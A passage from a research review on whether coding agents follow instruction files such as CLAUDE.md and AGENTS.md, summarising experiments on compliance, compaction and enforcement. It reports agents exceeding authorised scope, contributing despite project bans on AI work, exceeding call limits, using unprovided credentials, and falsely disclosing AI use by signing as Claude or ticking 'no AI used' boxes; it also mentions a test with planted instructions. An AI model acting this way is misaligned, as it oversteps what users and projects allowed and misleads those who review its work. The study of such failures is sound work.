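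A short file also leaves more room for code and test output, and gives developers less text to keep up to date. Caching makes cost less of a reason to shorten a file. According to an Anthropic help article, users pay the full token price for a large CLAUDE.md only once per session, and again after a long enough break.

In one case, a rule's position matters because the harness cuts off long files. Claude Code loads some instruction files only when the agent works in a particular folder or on a particular type of file. Soldani reports that, since version 2.1.309, these files have had a limit of 40,000 characters if the context window is 200,000 tokens. If a file is longer, the model receives only the start and a note to read the rest. Until it does, it does not have the rules after the cut.

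For files below that limit, the advice to put key rules first is harmless but unproven. It draws on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models are worse at finding information in the middle of a long text than at either end. McMillan did not find this effect in a 250-line file, but researchers have mostly observed it in much longer texts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also found no consistent link between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions.

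Position may matter more when an agent must follow many rules at once. McMillan scored only one rule, so his experiment did not test how well an agent follows 50 or 100. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews experiments that varied the number of instructions. In one, models wrote a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given words, each counted as one instruction. With few instructions, models broke early and late ones about equally often. At 150 to 200, they broke late ones noticeably more often, and at the highest numbers this difference disappeared. The best of the 20 models followed 68% of the instructions when given 500.

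Including a word in a report is much simpler than following a rule about database queries, and a list of 500 words is unlike any normal instruction file. Kutomanov's own experiment used an even simpler task: GPT-4o mini replaced words in a meaningless text. The model could apply 37 or 38 replacement rules at once with 95% accuracy. GPT-4o mini is small and old, and the figure does not translate directly into a number of coding rules.

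Where the harness inserts the rules can also affect compliance, and the effect differs between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules for an essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A rule that works well with one harness and model may therefore work less well with another, and McMillan tested only Claude Code.

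His rule was also unusually easy to follow. Adding a comment takes one line, whereas running all the tests before reporting success takes extra work at the right moment. The rates in his tables don't predict how often agents will follow rules of that kind, even though those rates happen to be close to the 59.8% average that Voria and colleagues found for varied instructions in real projects.

### Differences between tasks

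The table shows the five tasks on the starter project, averaged over all the conditions with an instruction file. The last column shows how the odds of compliance changed with each additional function the agent wrote. McMillan could not estimate this change for the first two tasks because the agent usually wrote only one function.

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance rate | Odds multiplied by, per further function |
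|---|---|---|---|
| Add a status-check address for the server | 1.0 | 82.6% | – |
| Add a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | – |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | 1.005 |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | 0.831 |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | 0.955 |

Compliance differed by 26.2 points between the sidebar and dashboard tasks, although they required similar numbers of functions. The largest difference between any two file lengths, rule positions or arrangements was 7.7 points.

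The sidebar task is the only one where the agent mainly changed existing code. The old functions had no `// @tracked` comment, so the agent may have copied the style it saw around it. But the two tasks also differ in subject, number of files and the kinds of function they need. McMillan declines to conclude that agents follow rules less often when changing old code than when writing new code. Testing that would take several tasks of each kind, all of similar difficulty.

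### Decline within a session

Across the main sessions, each further function had on average 5.6% lower odds of compliance than the one before (odds ratio 0.944, 95% interval 0.937 to 0.951). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. At a compliance rate of 68%, the odds are

0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125

After ten further functions at the average rate of decline, they are

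2.125 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.125 × 0.562 = 1.19

which corresponds to a compliance rate of 1.19 / (1 + 1.19), or about 54%. The rate falls by 14 percentage points over ten functions, and by only 1.3 points at the first step. A 5.6% reduction in odds is therefore much smaller than a loss of 5.6 percentage points per function.

The average combines very different results from individual tasks. If an agent started at 68% on all three of the longer tasks, the same calculation would give about 69% after ten more functions on the login system, 57% on the sidebar and 25% on the dashboard.

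The decline was also uneven within sessions. In 756 of 1,150 sessions, the agent left out the comment at least once, and in half of those, the first omission came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still added the comment to 55% of its functions. McMillan's average may therefore combine sessions in which the agent never gave the rule much weight with others in which it gradually stopped following the rule.

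Overall compliance rose again towards the end of a session, mostly because the agent had moved on to files that define whole pages and layouts, where it usually still added the comment. In files for smaller parts of a page on the dashboard task, compliance fell from 98% for the first three functions to 66% for functions 4 to 15 and 14% for functions 16 to 23.

McMillan noticed the decline only after looking at the data, so he presents it as a finding for others to replicate. The pattern is too strong to be due to chance. The same trend appeared on Umami (odds ratio 0.934) and with Opus 4.6 (0.971), although the latter's interval almost reaches 1.

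The main doubt is about why compliance fell during sessions. The agent chose the order in which it wrote the functions, so the later ones may have differed from the earlier ones. If agents tend to write small helper functions last and leave comments off them, compliance will fall during a session even if the agents remember the rule. An experiment could separate the effect of session length from that of function type by asking agents to write the same functions in different orders.

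### Longer sessions

Developers often send an agent several requests in one session, but McMillan did not test this. Dhuri looked for a decline in compliance over three successive requests and could not confirm one. With the rules file, new warnings from automatic checks rose by 2.18 per 100 added lines between the first request and the third (95% interval −0.08 to 4.96). This is weak evidence of a decline, because every warning that Dhuri examined in the finished code was a false alarm. Dhuri had also planned to test repeating the rules at each request, but did not run that comparison.

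Compliance declines more clearly in conversations outside coding. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models followed users' requirements, such as a style or length, over 50 turns. Most models scored below 60% by the last turn, although every active requirement had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Kutomanov notes that accuracy in these conversations fell by more than 11% even with only one requirement.

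A long session can also remove a rule from the context. Most harnesses compact the conversation, replacing it with a summary, when the context window is nearly full. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on long programming tasks, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the harness had instructed them to keep any lasting constraints.

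Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. These figures are based on a language model's judgements, and a second model's judgements gave a somewhat higher overall loss. The researchers suggest that an agent can recover the requirements for what to build from the code it has already written, but not the other two kinds of instruction.

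These rules came from users' messages. An instruction file stays on disk, so a harness can reload it after compaction. Moving a lasting rule from the chat into the file may therefore protect it, but the study did not test this. The omission of a rule from a summary also does not prove that the agent later broke it.

McMillan suggests using hooks to repeat important rules during a session and automatic checks to catch violations afterwards. He tested neither, but an experiment that Kutomanov describes gives some support for repetition. In conversations about images, three models had to follow up to six requirements scattered over 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

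## Rules that forbid an action or tell the agent to stop

The effect of a prohibition on agents' behavior is hard to measure because agents rarely do most of the things that developers forbid, even without a rule. McMillan could easily measure the effect of his comment rule because agents never followed it unprompted. Some of the prohibitions that Zhang and colleagues tested appeared to raise task success, but task success doesn't show whether a prohibition made agents less likely to do what it forbids.

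The clearest evidence that written limits change agents' behaviour comes from limits in the user's prompt, and there is less evidence for limits in instruction files. When a project banned AI contributions, agents almost always contributed anyway, even when the ban was quoted in a file that the harness loaded.

### Limits in the user's prompt

Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt stated the authorised scope. Claude Code exceeded the scope in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. The p-value of 0.00024 corresponds to 13 scenarios in which the agent exceeded the scope only without the statement, and none in which it did so only with the statement.

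The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs in Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In paired comparisons, removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model compared. The rates do not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work, because Qu kept only scenarios already shown to bring out differences in behaviour.

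Qu regards the zero as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent given explicit limits may check its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself. A developer who only wants the agent to stay within the limits may not mind this. The statement of the limits was also in the prompt next to the task, whereas a rule in an instruction file may be one of dozens.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports an even larger gap, but from a weaker comparison. The agents' memory systems still contained instructions that someone had withdrawn. The agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when no rule in the prompt opposed it and in 12.9% when the prompt prohibited it. However, the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without its prohibition, and in some scenarios the model would probably have refused anyway. For example, no agent deleted logs, which the researchers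 attribute to the model's training.

One scenario, about deleting backups, produced 83 of the 116 violations of a written prohibition. Only its rule had an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from a named officer. An exception may let an agent decide that the prohibition doesn't apply. But this scenario's withdrawn instruction was also the only one that claimed to override other rules, so either feature could explain the high number of violations.

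The wording of a prohibition may matter less. In the pilot for *ScopeBench* (2026), agents running security tests received their limits either in a short casual message or in a formal document with sections. Which version they received made no significant difference to how often they broke the limits.

### Project rules on AI contributions

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. Yang, He and Zhou (July 2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 455 such rules from 102 communities and tested four kinds:

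- Disclose: the contributor must state that AI was used.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- Refuse: the project does not accept AI contributions, so an agent should decline the task.
- Hand over: the agent must leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.

The benchmark has 106 recently closed issues from 49 repositories, and each issue tests one rule. The researchers chose simple bugs and checked that the rule was in the project's policy before the developers fixed the bug. The agent received the code from before the fix and had to produce commits and a pull request description.

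There were three conditions:

- Unaided: the policy stayed where the project kept it, for example in `CONTRIBUTING.md` or the pull-request template.
- Reminder: one sentence in AGENTS.md told the agent that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy.
- Quoted: AGENTS.md contained the rule itself, word for word.

A one-line CLAUDE.md imported AGENTS.md, so Claude Code loaded the same text as the other agents. For 19 of the 106 issues, the rule was already in a file that the harness loads, and agents ran these only in the unaided condition. They ran the other 87 in all three conditions. Each agent did one run per issue and condition, for a total of 19 + 3 × 87 = 280 runs.

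A language model judged most of the outcomes against human-written criteria and had to cite evidence from the record of the run. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent declined because of the project's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, but none of them counted as refusals because it had failed to finish the task in each one.

The table shows the compliance rates. Most cells represent 25 to 30 runs, and those for hand-over represent 9 or 10.

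| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclose, reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclose, quoted | 20% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Verify, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Verify, reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| Verify, quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
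| Refuse, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse, reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Refuse, quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Hand over, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On their own, agents opened the file containing the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of those 248 they had not opened the policy.

The quoted condition is the closer match to a rule in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, because it tests whether agents follow a rule already in their context. The unaided condition mostly tests whether agents look for a policy. Agents almost never saw the policy in that condition, so it is close to a baseline with no rule, and the gap between the unaided and quoted rates is a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect.

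### Disclosure rose, refusal did not

Quoting the disclosure rule increased compliance for three of the four agents. Claude Code complied in 23 of 30 runs, up from 11 of 30, a gain of 40 percentage points (rough 95% interval 17 to 63). Codex improved by similar amounts with both of its models, but DeepSeek did not improve.

Some disclosures were false. In runs with GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek, the agent sometimes signed the pull request as Claude. In some cases an agent ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been used. A search for the word "AI" in the description would have counted the false signatures as valid disclosures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should add the disclosure instead of the agent, since it has a record of which model is running.

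Quoting the verification rule barely changed how often the agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of runs with or without the rule. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4% of runs without the rule and 8% with it, a difference of one run. The paper's conclusion that disclosure and verification both recover once the rule reaches the agent is therefore too strong. Verification recovered only after feedback, which the researchers gave when an unaided run had broken a rule. They sent the agent one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. After that message, overall compliance with the verification rules reached 90% to 100%, and GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in all 27 runs it had to correct.

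When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs and the other three agents never refused. The difference between three refusals and none could easily be chance (p = 0.24, Fisher's exact test). Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, so the other agents might occasionally refuse too.

Feedback did little to make agents obey bans. When agents were told that the project did not accept AI contributions and were asked to withdraw their work, Claude Code did so in seven of 30 runs, DeepSeek in four of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. The abstract's claim that agents never refused under any condition does not account for these withdrawals or for GPT-5.5's refusals.

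No agent handed over the reserved step in any of its 9 or 10 valid unaided runs. The paper's text also gives 0% for the reminder and quoted conditions, but its results table marks both as impossible to estimate. The likely reason is that about 86 of the 87 issues that ran in all three conditions belong to the other three rules. Nearly all the hand-over rules must therefore have been in files that the harness already loaded. If so, the unaided result is the study's most direct evidence about real instruction files, though zero of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 33.6%. After feedback, DeepSeek handed over the step in three of nine runs and the other agents never did.

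### Why agents seldom stop

Yang and colleagues think agents follow instructions that add to their work but resist instructions to undo it. This fits the feedback results, where agents added missing checks more readily than they gave up finished fixes. It does not explain the quoted condition, in which the agent had the ban before it had written any code to undo.

A conflict with the user's request would explain both. The user asked for a fix, and the ban came from the project. An agent that gives priority to the user will write the fix no matter when it learns of the ban. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, rules in project files and user messages carried about equal weight. But those conflicts were about style, while a ban on AI contributions conflicts with the whole task.

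The scoring was also strict. The researchers treated the agents' prepared commits and description as a submission, although the agents did not submit them to the real project. A user might want the fix only for a private copy, which a ban on contributions would not necessarily cover. An agent could reasonably write the fix, warn the user about the ban and leave the decision to the user, but this would apparently have counted as a violation because partial compliance was scored as non-compliance. Nobody has measured how often agents give that warning.

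The researchers also conclude that more capable models are more stubborn, because GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew its work twice and GPT-5.5 never did. A difference of two runs in 30 is too small to support this, and GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that ever refused at the outset.

### Dhuri's tests at security boundaries

The contribution rules conflicted with the task. Dhuri tested rules that an agent could follow and still do its job, or at least honestly report that it could not. In separate sets of small repositories, the agent faced one of four boundaries: a service address marked as not for use, a destructive operation, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, or an unnecessary third-party package. The rules file for each test had one extra rule about that boundary.

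Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with DeepSeek each attempted five repositories per boundary, once in each arm, giving 15 runs per boundary in each arm. Dhuri turned off the harnesses' own permission prompts. At three of the boundaries, a program called a gate intercepted the agent's requests to a mock service, and blocked and recorded the forbidden ones.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 steps without an instruction file and two of 45 with the rules file. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked them all.

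Attempts were so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect, so a difference of one attempt is not useful evidence about the file. If the true rate without a file is three in 45 and the file halves it, an experiment would need about 670 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the four boundary hypotheses received a verdict, because Dhuri's pre-registered rules required at least 20 runs per arm.

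Dhuri had also planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate, but because of a scripting error they ran only with it. The records therefore show how often agents tried to cross these three boundaries but not how often they would have succeeded. The neutral-file arm ran only without the gate, and the same kinds of request reached the mock service in seven of its 45 runs. The neutral file has no rule about the boundaries, so its rate should be close to the no-file rate of three in 45. Yet those two arms differ by more than the no-file and rules-file arms do, which suggests how noisy the counts are.

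The fourth boundary, the unnecessary package, had no gate in any arm. Agents crossed it in none of 15 runs without a file and none of 15 with the rules file. Zero in 15 does not mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent crosses with probability p, the chance of no crossings in 15 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁵. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

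so the true rate could be as high as about 18% (a one-sided 95% bound) in either arm. A rules file that cut crossings from 18% to zero could have produced these results, and so could one that had no effect.

Agents also behaved well without the rules file, so the file had little to improve. When the approved service refused a request, they stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs with the file and all 15 without it. They asked a person before a destructive action no more often with the file (8 of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15).

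One secondary measure did change, the use of a credential that the task had not provided. OpenCode used one in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which forbade this, it tried once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. Dhuri calls five runs too few to prove an effect and plans to test it in another study. The study also had many secondary measures, and some will differ by chance. Still, the result suggests looking for an effect where the agent usually does the forbidden thing, because a prohibition can reduce the behavior most there.

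### Turning written rules into checks

Yang and colleagues recommend that projects serious about banning AI contributions use an enforced block, such as an automatic check that prevents the merge, or require human review. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied the wider choice between written rules and enforcement by measuring what agents did. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) ran no agents and only classified the rules that developers had written.

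ContextCov reads an instruction file and has language models turn its rules into checks:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" therefore becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. It sorts each rule by what a check would need to examine: the commands that the agent runs, the source code, or the structure of the project.
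3. It writes a small Python program for most rules. For rules that need judgement, such as one against reading another component's stored data, it writes criteria for a language model to apply.

Checks on commands run before the command does. If a file forbids `npm run compile`, the check blocks that command and shows the agent an error message that quotes the rule. Checks on code and structure run after the agent has made its changes and report the file and line at fault, so that the agent can fix the problem. The language model's judgements only produce warnings. Of the 788 checks in the experiment, 296 concerned commands, and the rest are closer to automatic review than to an enforced block.

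Sharma tested the checks on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. Because these projects had no instruction files at the time of the bugs, a language model wrote one for each of the 12 repositories from its existing documentation and settings. The agent ran once per task with the file alone, with the file plus criticism from Claude Opus 4.5, or with the file plus ContextCov. The last two conditions allowed up to five rounds of corrections.

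| Measure | File alone | File and model criticism | File and ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per task | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

With ContextCov, the agent no longer broke rules about commands or project structure, and all the remaining violations concerned source code. The agent also solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the file alone, and failed nine that it had solved with the file alone (p = 0.031). Extra rounds of feedback don't explain the gain by themselves, because the agent was allowed the same number of rounds when a model criticized its work, yet it solved slightly fewer tasks than with the file alone.

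The compliance figures favour ContextCov because its own checks scored the agent's work after giving the agent up to five rounds of feedback. The checks also make mistakes. Before the agent ran, Sharma applied them to the existing code and had people inspect 384 of the apparent violations, of which 82.8% were real. Some errors may come from reading vague rules strictly. For example, ContextCov interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind.

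The experiment also had no arm without an instruction file, so it shows that checks add to the effect of a written rule but not how much the rule achieved on its own. It doesn't report results for prohibitions separately from directives. Sharma presents ContextCov as a way to keep a well-meaning agent from breaking project rules by mistake, not as a security system.

### Security rules that Claude Code can enforce

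Claude Code has built-in controls that need no code, such as permission rules that block a command or require the user's approval, and a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Yan asked how many of the security rules in public CLAUDE.md files one of these controls could enforce.

The sample was 481 files from GitHub's code search. A program found 4,661 lines or sentences with words such as "must", "never" or "do not", and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the 4,661 by hand. A control counted as a match only if it covered the action, its target, any condition and whoever had to approve it, and did not block many safe actions.

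By this standard, only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching control (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under looser standards, the share was as high as about 16%. The table lists some of Yan's examples, shortened.

| Rule | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A permission rule can block this command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | A permission rule can require approval |
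| Never store API keys as plain text in production | No | No built-in control reads what a file contains |
| Never log passwords or customer locations | No | No built-in control reads what the logs contain |
| Delete a team only after all its members have shut down | No | No built-in control can see whether they have |

A developer can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control exists to enforce it, and has to check the documentation for each rule. In the model's labels, 23% of rules beginning with "never" had a matching control, as did 19% of those with "do not" and 25% of those with "always", with wide, overlapping intervals. These figures are too high because the model often counted controls that covered only part of a rule, but they show that strongly worded prohibitions are no more enforceable than other rules.

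The study's search for rule words found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Yan excluded hooks because they require code, so a rule without a matching control may still be enforceable. The model labeled about half of the 870 rules as checkable by a simple added program, but nobody verified those labels. Yan also did not check whether projects had turned on the controls that exist. Because the study ran no agents, it cannot show how often agents break the other 95.6% of rules, or whether writing them down has any effect.

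### Written permission rules as a remedy

SWE-Misbehavior tests written instructions in the agent's prompt rather than in a repository file. The benchmark has about 7,400 coding tasks and measures 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including changing code that the task did not mention, deleting files and unnecessarily altering the computer's software environment.

Do and colleagues ran two agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one arm, they added permission rules to the prompt that targeted the most common failures they had seen. Other arms used enforcement or specialised tools, such as a tool that can change only one function at a time. CODE-KIT, their own method, uses another model to select the rules and tools for each task. Progent, from other researchers, enforces permissions while the agent runs.

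| Arm | Average misbehaviour, smolagents | Average misbehaviour, OpenHands | Environment changes, smolagents | Environment changes, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 12.77% | 18.19% | 6.50% | 26.17% |
| Written permission rules | 13.02% | 17.04% | 8.33% | 17.61% |
| Specialised tools | 10.54% | 15.79% | 2.00% | 18.39% |
| Selected rules and tools (CODE-KIT) | 6.11% | 12.31% | 7.39% | 16.39% |
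| Enforced permissions (Progent) | Not comparable | Not comparable | 2.50% | 12.22% |

On average, written rules made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that prompting makes an agent aware of limits but leaves it with the same broad tools, so it keeps making the same mistakes.

However, the average is a poor measure of how well agents obey prohibitions, because two of its 11 parts instead measure whether the agent read the right files and whether it completed the task. Written rules made both agents better at reading the right files but raised the rate of uncompleted tasks, from 32% to 44% for smolagents and from 40% to 47% for OpenHands. Without those two parts, average misbehaviour rose slightly for smolagents, from 6.2% to 6.7%, and fell for OpenHands, from 11.1% to 9.4%. The rules may therefore have reduced unwanted actions in OpenHands, though it also completed fewer tasks.

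In both agents, enforced permissions reduced unnecessary changes to the environment more than written rules did. Do and colleagues warn that Progent's results on this measure are not directly comparable with the others, because Progent blocks actions while the agent is working, which lowers the count whatever the agent tries to do. A developer who only wants to prevent an action would want a block to have this effect.

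CODE-KIT had the lowest average, but it does not enforce a block. OpenHands kept its ordinary file editor and command line alongside the specialised tools, and still used the ordinary ones to make unrequested changes. CODE-KIT also includes written rules, so its advantage over the specialised tools could come from the rules, the selection or both.

### Limits on how long an agent works

A step limit tells the agent to stop, and breaches are easy to count. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it, with a limit on how many times each could call the model per turn.

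In three runs with Claude Code, the limit on calls was only an instruction in the prompt. The writing agent often exceeded it, and once made 67 calls against a limit of 30. In eight runs with CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, no agent exceeded the limit because the harness stopped making calls when it was reached. The Claude Code runs show that agents do break a clear numerical limit when nothing enforces it. They don't show whether the written limit had any effect, because there were no runs without one.

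CodeScribe also restricted which commands the agent could run, and each rejected command used up one of the agent's calls. With Opus 5, the translation cost $0.95 to $1.07 per finished file in CodeScribe and $1.18 to $1.88 in Claude Code. With Sonnet 5, CodeScribe was more expensive, at about $2 per file compared with $1.12 in Claude Code. Dhruv and colleagues report that Sonnet 5 used much of its allowance retrying failed commands, some of which had failed because of the restrictions. Each comparison involves only one to three runs per harness, and the harnesses differ in more than enforcement. But an agent that is repeatedly blocked may need a clear message about what it can do instead.

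## Why the studies disagree: confounds and sample size

Some of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, for example, so their result cannot contradict a finding about task success. The table compares the designs of eight studies.

| Study | Agents and models | Tasks | Arms | Runs per task and arm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
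| Gloaguen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.1 mini or GPT-5.2; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5; Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 138 from CTXBENCH, 300 from SWE-bench Lite | No file, model-generated file, developer-written file (CTXBENCH only) | 1 | Hidden tests, steps, cost |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex with gpt-5.2-codex | 124 small pull requests | With and without AGENTS.md | 1 | Time, tokens |
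| Khatri | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.5 | 15 for Claude Code, 17 for Codex | No file, always on, on demand | 3 | Hidden tests, time, tokens, tool calls |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 58 borderline tasks, 35 for single rules | No rules and many sets of rules | 1, with some no-rule measurements repeated | Hidden tests |
| McMillan | Claude Code, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 | 5 on the main project | No file and 23 variants of a file | 10 | Whether each function has a required comment |
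| Huang and colleagues | 12 models | 60 | All rules present | 3 | Compliance with each rule |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5; OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 106 issues | Unaided, reminder, quoted rule | 1 | Compliance with one rule per issue |
| Dhuri | Claude Code with Opus 5.5; Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol; Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash; OpenCode with DeepSeek | 20 small applications, about 12 for three of the agents | No file, rules file, neutral file | 1 | Hidden tests, forbidden actions |

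The studies also selected their instruction files differently. Lulla and colleagues started with 132 repositories, 89 of which had a single AGENTS.md in the root directory. They sampled 10 of the 26 files in this group that covered conventions, structure and a project description. Khatri accepted only files he rated good or excellent. Both methods favour better files, so they would tend to overstate the benefit of a typical one.

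### Tasks that leave no room for an effect

Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, with or without the file, pull the average effect towards zero. For example, if a quarter of the tasks are borderline and the file raises success on those by 12 percentage points, overall success rises by only 3 points.

In pilot runs by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code always solved 47% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and never solved 27%. Including these tasks dilutes the measured effect of an instruction file. Testing only borderline tasks, which an agent solves in some runs but not others, avoids this problem, but different agents have different borderline tasks. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one agent. On one pdm task, Claude Code passed four of nine runs and Codex passed none. On another, Claude Code passed all nine and Codex passed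 six.

Some of these six tasks could look borderline by chance. An agent that solves a task 95% of the time has a 37% chance of failing at least one of nine attempts, which would make the task look borderline. Tasks that were hard for one agent also tended to be hard for the other (Spearman's correlation 0.75, where 1 means an identical ranking).

Differences in borderline tasks could help explain why agents within the same study respond differently to a file. Khatri suggests they could explain why Lulla and colleagues reached a different result from Gloaguen and colleagues, but they cannot be the main reason, because Lulla and colleagues did not measure task success.

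Studies need to screen tasks separately for each agent, using a measure that means the same thing in every harness. Khatri first judged how demanding a task was by counting turns, which wrongly excluded eight demanding tasks because Codex records a whole session as one turn. He recovered them by counting tool calls instead.

Screening tasks with only a few runs introduces another bias. Zhang and colleagues kept a task if the agent solved it once or twice in three attempts. A task that the agent solves 95% of the time has about a 14% chance of passing this screen, usually because of one unlucky failure. The agent will probably do better on such a task next time, with or without a file, so an experimenter who used the screening scores as the baseline would wrongly attribute that improvement to the file. If most of the selected tasks were ones the agent rarely solves, the bias would go the other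 way.

The remedy is to discard the screening scores and measure a new baseline alongside the other arms. Zhang and colleagues measured a new baseline, but they ran each task only once, and the baseline rose by ten points in their next experiment.

Screening for borderline tasks can also hide harm. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a rules file. Such a screen would have removed most of the tasks on which the rules file later caused failures. An experiment meant to detect harm should therefore include some tasks that the agent reliably solves.

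### What the benchmark already provides

A detailed task description may give the agent the same information as the instruction file, which pushes the file's estimated effect towards zero. For new features, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write a precise specification covering inputs, outputs, error handling and the exact wording of any messages. Success on SWE-bench rose by about 15 points with such descriptions when the agents had no instruction file.

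Lulla and colleagues used a model to write the task descriptions and gave it the developers' change and a list of the project's files. The descriptions could therefore point the agent to the right part of the project, as an overview in AGENTS.md might. Khatri used the developers' own pull request descriptions, but developers usually write these after writing the solution and may mention how it works. To avoid this problem, an experimenter can use the request that the developers would normally have typed. Testing each task with both a short and a detailed description would show how much the file's effect depends on the wording of the task.

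Hidden tests also miss many benefits of an instruction file, such as a changelog entry or the right choice of logging library. For one CTXBENCH task, they covered only 2.5% of the changed code. These gaps push the estimated benefit towards zero. A test may also lower the success rate measured with the file by failing an agent for following a rule that conflicts with the task, as happened to Codex in Dhuri's experiment. Experimenters should decide before the first run whether the task or the file takes priority in a conflict.

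Models may also know popular Python projects from training. An instruction file would then add less information, so its estimated effect would be smaller than in an unfamiliar project. Gloaguen and colleagues raise this limitation and suggest testing less common programming languages. Private projects would provide another test.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the source of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, and found tests that reject correct solutions, along with evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, the agent never solves the task, and any benefit from the file goes undetected. If a test depends on an arbitrary detail that the agent sometimes gets right, the task will look borderline. A screen for borderline tasks may therefore select faulty ones, whose results add noise unrelated to the file.

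Experimenters can read the tests for each borderline task to check that they accept a second correct solution. Using tasks newer than the model's training data reduces the risk that the model remembers the answer. Experimenters must also remove later project history, which may contain the fix. Khatri removed it and blocked access to GitHub. Lulla and colleagues returned each project to its earlier state, but their description of the setup does not mention removing the later history. An agent that found the fix there could finish quickly in both arms.

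Stephanie Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives three conditions for trusting a benchmark score: the tasks resemble the intended work, the agent has not seen the solutions, and the tests reject incorrect code. For an instruction-file experiment, the tests must also accept correct code written in the style the file requires.

### Whether and how the file reaches the model

If the harness does not load the instruction file, the experiment may compare two effectively identical arms. The estimated effect will then be close to zero even if the file would have helped. Zarzycki counted projects with instruction files and found that 43% had only an AGENTS.md, which older versions of Claude Code would not have loaded.

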